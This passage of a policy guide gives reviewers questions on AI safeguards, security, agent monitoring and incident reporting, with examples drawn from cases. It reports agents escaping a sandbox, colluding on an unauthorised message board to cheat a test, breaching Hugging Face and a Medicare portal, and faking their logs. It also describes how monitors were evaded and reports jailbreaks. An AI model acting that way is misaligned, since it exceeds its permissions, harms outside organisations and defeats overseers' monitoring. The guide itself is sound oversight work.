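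The objection doesn't show that the delay is false, and Anthropic had mentioned a similar delay in its October filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a reviewer could settle most of the doubt with three documents: the training schedule from before the decision, the usage logs from the new model's first 14 days, and a list of the projects Anthropic exempted as safety work.

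## Questions about safeguards, security and incident response

The risk estimate for Heron assumed that its safeguards would stop four in five attempts to cause harm. If they stopped only half, the added risk would rise from $0.3 billion a year to $0.75 billion. If somebody stole Heron and gave it to the same groups, the safeguards would stop none of their attempts. The estimate also left out any harm that Heron might do without an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. Reviewers can use the questions below, numbered from 20, to get evidence on these risks and on what a developer does when something goes wrong.

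### Misuse

> 20. What should each safeguard stop, and whom?

A good answer states which step in the threat model each safeguard blocks and what kind of person it should stop. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, for example, may stop a curious teenager but not a patient professional. Identity checks stop anonymous customers, though someone with a stolen passport can get past them.

Such a list can reveal that several safeguards have the same weakness. Suppose Heron has refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each stops 80 percent of attempts. If they fail independently, only 0.8 percent of attempts get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one way of wording a request gets past all three, up to 20 percent of attempts could succeed. The reviewer therefore needs a test of the three together. A developer who answers "We take a layered approach to safety" is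 being evasive, because they haven't shown that the layers fail for different reasons.

> 21. How much skilled effort did it take to get past the safeguards, and who tried?

Determined experts can often get past a model's safeguards eventually, so the time they needed is more informative than whether they succeeded. The evidence should include the number of testers, their experience, the hours they spent and the access they had. Experience matters because people who have tested a dozen other models will test the safeguards much harder in twenty hours than beginners will. The evidence should also show whether the testers found one method that worked for many harmful requests or got only a single bad answer.

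The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses an example safety case to connect results like these to a decision about release. For Heron, getting past the safeguards might take 40 hours of skilled work, and only 10 of the 50 groups in the estimate would persist that long, which gives the 20 percent. If somebody then posts a method online that takes four hours, and 30 groups could manage that, the share rises to 60 percent and the added risk to $0.9 billion a year, even though Heron hasn't changed.

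> 22. How quickly do you fix a flaw after someone reports it?

Suppose such a flaw lets every attempt through until it is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over the year. If Heron's developer takes 30 days to fix it, the average share of attempts that get past the safeguards that year rises from 20 to about 27 percent. If the fix takes one day, the share hardly changes. This calculation probably understates the harm from a slow fix, since a group that gets its answers during those 30 days can keep them.

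The best evidence is a log from the developer's previous model that gives the date of each report, the date of each fix, and the result of testing the fix. Testing also has to continue after launch, because people keep inventing new methods of attack. OpenAI has such an arrangement with the British institute, whose testers began attacking its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and did not stop at launch. Responding quickly to reports also matters commercially, now that a flaw report has led to the suspension of Anthropic's models.

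### The British template

Britain's AI Security Institute has turned questions like these into a template that developers can fill in. The template accompanies *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five principles that work as consecutive steps. The steps would apply to Heron roughly as follows.

1. **State the requirement.** The developer writes down which harm the safeguards must prevent, which people they must stop, and what it is assuming about them. Heron's safeguards might have to stop a group with basic biology training and two months to spare from getting help with a pathogen.
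2. **Describe the safeguards.** The description covers those that act on the model's answers, those that limit who can use it, and those that keep the protection working over time, such as monitoring and a channel for reporting flaws.
3. **Gather evidence that they are sufficient.** The developer reports attempts to get past the safeguards, along with other kinds of evidence, and explains the weaknesses of each. A test in English, for instance, may show little about requests in Korean.
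4. **Plan the checks after release.** The developer decides how often to test again and which events, such as a new method circulating online, should prompt an earlier test.
5. **Justify the conclusion.** The developer explains why the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement from the first step, and invites criticism, ideally from outsiders.

Much of the template's value comes from its order, because the developer has to set the requirement before presenting its results. The template also takes little effort to complete, since a careful developer will already have most of the answers.

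It still lets the developer choose the requirement, and a low one is easy to satisfy. It also covers only misuse, so a developer could complete it perfectly without mentioning that 400 employees can copy the model or that its agents sometimes leave their test environment.

### Theft of the model

The European Commission had good reason to ask about theft in its August requests. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a developer can't get a stolen copy back.

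> 23. Which attackers should your security withstand, and which is it not built for?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels that a developer can use to answer this question. Each level is based on the strongest attack that a system could probably defeat.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
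| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations on ordinary operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

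A developer that claims level 3 is admitting that a foreign intelligence agency could probably steal the model, and the reviewer can include that possibility in the risk estimate. If the developer says only "We use industry-leading security," the reviewer can't rule out any attacker, even an amateur.

Requiring level 5 security for every model would fail the test of necessity. RAND thought in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work with government help. Theft also matters less once free models catch up, and in hacking ability they have recently done so within four to seven months. A developer could reasonably guard a model heavily at first and relax security later, unless the model has a dangerous ability that no free model has matched.

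> 24. Who has tried to steal the model on your behalf, and how far did they get?

The reviewer should ask for a report from outside security testers that explains what they were and weren't allowed to attack, what they reached and how long the developer took to notice them. A security certificate is weaker evidence, since it mostly shows that the company has written procedures. The reviewer should also ask how many people could copy the model's weights without a colleague's approval. This number is easy to check, and a developer can usually reduce it without slowing research much.

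### The model's own conduct

> 25. What can your agents reach, including during training and tests?

A good answer covers access to the internet, other agents, passwords, customer data and the company's own systems, including access by indirect routes. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the July incident that cutting off direct internet access is not enough if agents can reach another system that has it. The answer should also cover versions used inside the company as well as the one customers use, since developers often remove safeguards for internal work.

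> 26. Who or what watches the agents, and which activity does nobody watch?

Most developers will have an impressive answer to the first half of the question. One common method is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automatic system reads a model's written reasoning and actions and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The second half is more useful, because a developer can monitor 95 percent of its agents and leave out the most dangerous 5 percent.

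The developer should also specify when its own policy requires safeguards against misbehaving models. Fortune (2026) reports that in February, safety experts claimed OpenAI had failed to apply safeguards that its framework required once GPT-5.3-Codex reached "high" cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model hadn't shown. A reviewer who had asked for the exact condition, and for evidence that the model didn't meet it, could have raised this disagreement before the launch.

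> 27. Who can stop the agents, how quickly, and on what evidence?

The evidence here is a written rule, the names of the people on duty, and the time the last real or practice shutdown took. After July, OpenAI adopted a rule that is a good model for others. If the staff who receive one of the most serious alerts can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Because the default is to pause, employees who are still unsure know what to do.

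### Would these questions have caught the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The most active was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

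*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on a test, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how it was scored. OpenAI models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI came forward five days later.

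Neither the misuse questions nor the British template would have revealed the problem, because nobody was misusing the models. The theft questions probably wouldn't have revealed it either, though a thorough outside test of OpenAI's internal security might have found one of the weak points by luck.

More worryingly, the obvious question about the test environment would also have failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated the environment. The agents used flaws that nobody knew about. If asked in June what these agents could reach, OpenAI's managers might have answered wrongly, but in good faith, that the agents had no internet access.

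Question 26 would have been much more useful. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its main training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. A reviewer who asked only whether OpenAI monitored its agents would have been reassured by a truthful yes. Asking what the monitoring did not cover should have revealed a hacking test with reduced safeguards and no monitor. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for, but even a mediocre monitor would have had some chance of detecting the problem.

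Question 27 would have exposed a second weakness. On 27 June an alert led responders to agents that were already using an improvised message board in the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage didn't grasp the significance of the message board. The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. If the new 30-minute rule had covered this alert, they should have paused the runs by about 12:35.

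The case also suggests a question that belongs on any reviewer's list:

> 28. What warning signs have your staff seen in the past 90 days, and who decided what to do about them?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team noticed a message board and forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board, so their answer to a reviewer's question about warning signs would have been honest but incomplete. Reviewers should put this question to the people who run the tests and respond to alerts, and should request the alert log along with the answer.

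This analysis benefits from hindsight. In June, the unmonitored hacking test would have been one gap among perhaps dozens, and a reviewer might have worried about a different one. There was also no launch to prompt a review, because this was a research model. Nearly everything public about why the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises, but their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and its response.

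### Incident reports

> 29. Which events do you report, to whom, and how soon after you learn of them?

California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. But a deadline does little good if an event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident. For example, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this didn't clearly count as a security breach or as serious harm, the categories for which the EU code sets deadlines. A good answer therefore includes examples of events that the developer would report even though nobody was hurt.

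OpenAI's own rules have a different gap, because they set no fixed timetable for publishing the more serious incidents. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which any employee can flag an incident for investigation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The cases without a timetable are the complex ones, which often affect outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case.

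### The Medicare case

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending for a test. It got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, at 2:42 am, the company emailed a public inbox for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's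 AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for the first 54 days, and then knew about it for 29 days without telling anyone in the government. The news then took another nine days to pass through the government.

Question 29 is mainly relevant to the 29-day gap. If a reviewer had asked it in advance, OpenAI would have had to give a deadline for telling victims or admit that it had none. The reviewer could also have asked whom OpenAI would contact, and "a public inbox" would have been an obviously poor answer. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better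 to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

There is some reason to check an incident before reporting it. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and frequent false alarms would lead their security teams to ignore later notices. The sensible compromise is to send two notices. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia the first within perhaps three days, saying only that an agent seemed to have reached non-public files on its portal on 19 June. It could then have sent the details in September.

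The question would not have affected the nine days. Services Australia at first rated the incident's impact as "low", and its security chief hadn't thought to involve the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked. Governments need to decide who they should call about an incident before they can fault a developer for calling the wrong person.

Nor would it have shortened the first 54 days, which call for a different question:

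> 30. How would you find an incident that nobody has reported to you?

Developers can't rely on victims to notice a breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A good answer covers how long the developer keeps records of what its agents did, how much of them it searches, and how many planted incidents the search finds. Searching old records is expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on computing for its review, so watching agents while they work will be cheaper for most developers.

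### Do detailed answers help attackers?

Developers can reasonably object to writing a file that lists what each safeguard misses, because it would be valuable to a criminal. Most of the evidence above, however, describes how well a safeguard works rather than how to defeat it. An attacker who learns that experts took 40 hours to get past Heron's filters still has to spend the 40 hours. A public league table of such figures would be unwise because it would show attackers which developer to try first.

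Some answers are dangerous to disclose, such as a description of a flaw the developer hasn't fixed. The developer can withhold the technical details until the fix is ready, or let the reviewer read them on its premises. Wijk and colleagues worked this way and were early examples of evaluators placed inside a company. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

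The objection applies most strongly to the records that reviewers keep themselves. A government office that stores details of every leading developer's weaknesses would be a prime target for foreign spies. OpenAI's agents accessed data in at least five Australian government websites without setting out to attack a government. Reviewers should therefore keep as few of these details as they can, even if this makes it harder for a colleague to check their work later.

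### Do questions about named safeguards freeze today's methods?

Suppose a regulator had required chain-of-thought monitoring in August 2026, just after OpenAI explained how useful it would have been. The method works only as long as models write down their reasoning in a form that people or other models can follow, and AISI has already found that models often cheat without mentioning it in that reasoning. If monitoring stops working but the rule remains, a developer might have to keep paying for it, and the reviewer might still find it reassuring.

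One remedy is to ask what the safeguard does and mention a method only as an example: "What would catch an agent that goes beyond its task, and how many planted cases did it catch last month?" A developer with a better method can then describe it. Another remedy is to give each named method an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for keeping it.

Questions that ask only about the job a safeguard must do are easier to answer vaguely. They also demand more of the reviewer, who has to understand an unfamiliar method well enough to judge it. For basic precautions, such as requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights, naming a method saves everyone time and carries little risk of locking developers into one method.

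### Asking for an outcome or for a method

People who write building rules face the same choice. An outcome rule would require that everyone can leave a theatre within three minutes of a fire alarm. A method rule would require two staircases of a certain width. The outcome rule lets an architect find a cheaper solution, but inspectors can't test that solution in a real fire, so they often check the number of staircases instead.

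| Subject | Outcome question | Method question | More useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | How many skilled hours did it take to get past the safeguards? | Do you filter both requests and answers? | Outcome |
| Theft | Has anyone stolen the model? | How many people can copy the weights alone? | Method |
| Agents' conduct | How many planted escapes did your monitors catch? | Which activity do the monitors not cover? | Both |
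| Incident reports | How long did you take to tell the last ten victims? | Whom do you call, and what if nobody answers? | Outcome, if there is a record |

Outcome questions work when someone can measure the result before serious harm occurs, and often enough for the measurement to be reliable. They suit filters well, because testers can make hundreds of attempts to get past a filter without hurting anyone. A developer that reaches 200 hours with an unusual method deserves the same credit as one that reaches it with standard filters.

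Questions about methods work better than questions about outcomes when the bad outcome is rare or hard to see. A developer with excellent security would say "Nobody has stolen our model", but so would a developer that hadn't noticed the theft. OpenAI's leaders could have sincerely said in early July that they knew of no attack by their agents on another company. Asking them which tests had no monitor would have got a more useful answer.

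The usual complaint about method questions is that a developer can truthfully report having a safeguard and still be unsafe, as OpenAI's test environment showed. Outcome questions have a similar weakness, because a monitor that catches 19 of 20 planted escapes may miss kinds that nobody thought to plant. The reviewer therefore needs to ask both kinds of question about agents. If Heron's developer wants to replace its monitor, it could run the old and new ones side by side for a month. The reviewer could then let it drop the old one if the new one covers the same activity and catches at least as many planted cases.

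## How a reviewer checks the answers

A developer could answer all 30 questions truthfully and still leave the reviewer with a false picture. OpenAI has reported that its monitors miss less than 0.1 percent of traffic in one category of its agents' internal activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that this category did not include the unmonitored tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A reviewer who saw only the percentage would have been falsely reassured.

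Suppose that one in five of the claims developers make about their safeguards is false. If a reviewer asks whether a claim is true, every developer with a true claim will say yes, and so will perhaps 95 percent of those with a false one, because they are mistaken or lying. A yes therefore lowers the chance that the claim is false only from 20 percent to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.8), or about 19 percent. A check that catches half of all false claims and never rejects a true one would lower it to 11 percent, and one that catches nine in ten would lower it to about 2 percent.

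Written answers are still worth having, because they commit the developer to something definite that a reviewer can check. There are six main ways to do that, roughly in order of cost:

| Means of checking | Access needed | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with published documents | None | Contradictions and dropped promises | Errors the developer repeats everywhere |
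| Signed statement with penalties | The name of a responsible executive | Nothing directly, but it discourages lies | Honest mistakes |
| Interviews and protected reports | Employees, in private | Warnings that never reached managers | Problems no employee noticed |
| Inspection of records | Logs, test results, written approvals | Claims that the files don't support | Events that nobody recorded |
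| Independent retesting | The model, with and without safeguards | Weak tests and overrated safeguards | How the company uses the model itself |
| Evaluators inside the company | Systems, staff and files together | Flaws in safeguards as they actually run | Whatever the agreement puts off limits |

### Comparing documents, and grading them

The easiest check is to compare a developer's commitments with its later documents and actions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its safety framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests, but the final version, from August 2025, had none. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report both discrepancies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anyone with the documents could have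 found them in an afternoon.

A government reviewer can also compare what a developer publishes with what it submits in confidence. A reviewer who did this with Anthropic's August risk report would have found that the public and private versions differed on how much the company's research had accelerated.

Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. These four areas count equally. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two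 researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. The graders call their benchmark aspirational, so 18 percent doesn't mean that a company does only a fifth of what safety requires. A more useful figure is 54 percent, the score a hypothetical framework would get if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. If a company says one of those best practices is impractical, a reviewer can point to a competitor that has already committed to it.

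No company scored above 10 percent on finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, so a reviewer can't assume that anyone at those companies has already checked the answers.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their conduct. The companies had made eight promises to the Biden administration, Apple in 2024 and the other 15 in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company had published nothing that earned credit. It may have had almost no security, or it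 may have had excellent security and kept it private, which would be sensible up to a point.

Both studies have this limitation, because they grade documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate one that promises much but does little of it. They also check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good, so a company gets credit for a capability threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The choice of documents can also change the ranking. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 in their study, but AI Lab Watch, which also counts other evidence of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

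A high score can go out of date. The graders gave their top score to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced nine months later, dropping its promise to delay dangerous development. The graders also have a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a sceptic can check whether they were generous to G42.

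### A signature with a penalty

Since 2002, after the fraud at the energy company Enron, American law has required the chief executives of listed companies to certify their accounts, and anyone who knowingly certifies false ones can go to prison. The head of Heron's developer could sign a similar statement: "I have asked the heads of testing and security whether these answers are complete, and I know of nothing that makes them misleading." Most of the benefit comes from the awkward questions that an executive who is personally at risk asks colleagues before signing.

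A penalty deters lying only if it is large enough. If a false answer would save Heron's developer ten days of delay at $1 million a day, and the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the fine has to exceed $50 million before the developer would lose money on average by lying. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. A voluntary American review has no such fine, although knowingly lying to a government agency about something material is already a federal crime.

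No penalty would have corrected OpenAI's honest mistake about its test environment, because its managers could have signed in good faith.

### What the staff know

Charnock and colleagues observe that employees often know things that no document records, and that in informal conversation they may mention worries they haven't taken to management. A reviewer who talked with the people who run OpenAI's tests, for example, might have learned about the message board that the company's incident leaders didn't know about.

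Employees can also become more guarded when an outsider is around, or move sensitive discussions to channels the outsider can't see. A reviewer can reduce this problem by choosing whom to interview, for example from the past three months' on-call list, and by speaking to them without a manager or company lawyer present. Asking several people the same factual question separately takes little effort and shows where the official account is unreliable.

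Employees, not reviewers, decide when to make protected reports. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Such reports may be the only way to discover a deliberate lie without much effort. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since employees may be content, afraid or unaware of a problem. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the Medicare breach for 54 days, so nobody could have reported it during that time.

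### Inspecting the records

If a tenth of the files are bad, a reviewer who inspects 30 at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one bad file. If only one in 100 is bad, the chance is 26 percent. Random inspection is therefore a good way to detect general sloppiness, but it is likely to miss a single memo warning against the launch. To find that memo, the reviewer needs a precise request, like the earlier one for every written objection from the 60 days before Heron's release.

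Records of what AI agents did can be incomplete or false even when no person has altered them. When METR and its partner Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because test environments had reset or stopped early. The agents had also learned to fake entries, so in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, the recorded commands and results didn't match what the agents had done.

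Reading such records is also expensive. Charnock and colleagues put the cost of the AI-assisted analysis at roughly $400,000, and the AI agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable. Developers may also fear that a court will make them hand over a file they showed to a reviewer, as when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Patent lawsuits offer a partial solution, in which the other side's experts read secret source code on a secured computer, every visit is logged, and no copies leave the room.

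### Running the tests again

To retest a model independently, a reviewer needs its final version, a version without safeguards, and enough time. A reviewer who only wants to catch a serious misstatement can do much less testing than the developer did. If Heron's developer reports no successful attacks in 300 attempts, the reviewer could run 60 more. If the true success rate were 5 percent, those 60 attempts would produce at least one success about 95 percent of the time.

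The final version of a model is often the hardest thing for a reviewer to get access to. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got past the safeguards for all kinds of harmful cyber requests. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, and concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This conclusion is slightly harsh, since outside testers did look at the model, although OpenAI had picked them.

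Outside tests also leave a gap that better access to the model would not have fixed. Most are run through a remote connection to a copy of the model, so they can show how it handles a tester's task but not which passwords it holds inside the company or whether anyone is monitoring it there.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work, and they usually work in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

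That person found several flaws. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. When an agent handed work to a subordinate agent, the subordinate wasn't monitored. Simple tricks of wording also reliably got past the monitors, even when the monitors had been warned about them. Anthropic apparently didn't know about these flaws, so a signature, an interview or a repeat of its capability tests would probably have missed them, and finding them was well worth three weeks of one person's time.

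The second assessment, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, was harder and took six days in the office instead of the planned two. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved or inspect infrastructure data directly, so they depended on OpenAI for the material. They asked how OpenAI had compiled the data, and they got a fuller set of transcripts, which is easier to do in an office than by email.

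Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out seven choices that a developer and its evaluators must make. They focus on AI that developers use internally.

| Design choice | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of agents; limits on what agents can reach; whether models have unwanted aims | All three, as a minimum |
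| How to gather evidence | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When, if not continuously | When the developer agrees; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | On a schedule, and again after serious incidents or changes |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Settled beforehand, with reasons for any refusal |
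| Publication | Nothing; a bare statement; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where serious findings go | No set route; a senior employee; the board; the government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government |

Some American industries already have permanent inspectors. The nuclear regulator stations at least two at every nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without one. The argument for having them at AI companies is that internal systems change constantly, so a clean result in March may no longer hold in May.

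The main argument against placing inspectors permanently at a company is that those who work with the staff every day may come to see things their way. Nuclear and banking regulators rotate their inspectors for this reason, but each replacement has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and few people are qualified. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers from outside the company could check the inspector's findings periodically instead. This is less demanding than rotation, though the reviewers will see only what the inspector thought worth recording.

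Developers worry more about trade secrets, since an evaluator might overhear something and later join a competitor. Banking also has a rule for this, which makes certain senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they have supervised. An evaluator under such a rule could pose less risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

The rules on publication are the most likely to decide whether the public learns anything. An exit clause would let a developer stop the report after seeing the findings, which might persuade a nervous company to take part. But if companies use it only when the findings are bad, the published reports will look good however the companies behave. Charnock and colleagues want a guarantee that developers can't block publication. At OpenAI, the company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description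 of the work.

The last choice matters less for a government review, because the authority can require the evaluators to report to it directly. In METR's pilot, Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but METR's account mentions no procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to act.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team desks, company laptops and continuing access like that of its own risk assessors. Under his terms, the company may redact information that is commercially or security sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to others, but it may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access too.

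The commercial exception needs the closest scrutiny. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. Outsiders needed those forecasts to check the company's claim about its threshold.

### Auditors that the company hires

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on auditors. According to the official statement quoted by CNA, the six signatories have until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The Super Intelligence Force settled these dates with the companies on 3 December, but the accord remains nonbinding, according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses the deadline will therefore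 face some embarrassment but no legal penalty.

A company could also meet the deadline with a weak auditor. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so most of the seven choices above will depend on contracts between the companies and the auditors they hire. The accord does at least cover models during training, when the summer's trouble began, as well as after release.

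Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance. He promises in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that officials won't just wait for companies to say they have done the work. If the government does check some of the auditors' findings, the scheme will be much stronger than the one-page plan suggests.

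From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with duties that include publishing a safety framework. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer tested its model before the date it promised. A promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to audit, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded contain many such promises. The audit may therefore be toughest on the developers that made the clearest commitments, unless the state also requires developers to make their commitments clearer.

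The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposes independent verification organisations, which are officially recognised private bodies that check developers' safety. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the bill would also let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic danger. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for a similar system of verification called regulatory markets. In their version, the government decides what result it wants and licenses several private bodies to work out how to test for it. Each developer must use one of these bodies, and the government withdraws the licence of any that does the job badly.

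Competing verifiers may well invent better tests than a single office would. They may also compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take a bundle of mortgages to whichever agency rated it highest. The threat to withdraw a licence helps only if the government can recognise a bad verifier, and to do that it has to repeat some of the verifier's work.

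The standard will matter as much as the licence. The US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), an earlier draft from the same sponsors, calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is the balance test from the beginning, and it is sensible. But honest experts could put the yearly risk from Heron anywhere between $500,000 and $50 billion, so a verifier could pass almost any model without lying by choosing a figure near the bottom of that range.

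### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters, and whether anyone can fix it, comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

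Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters.

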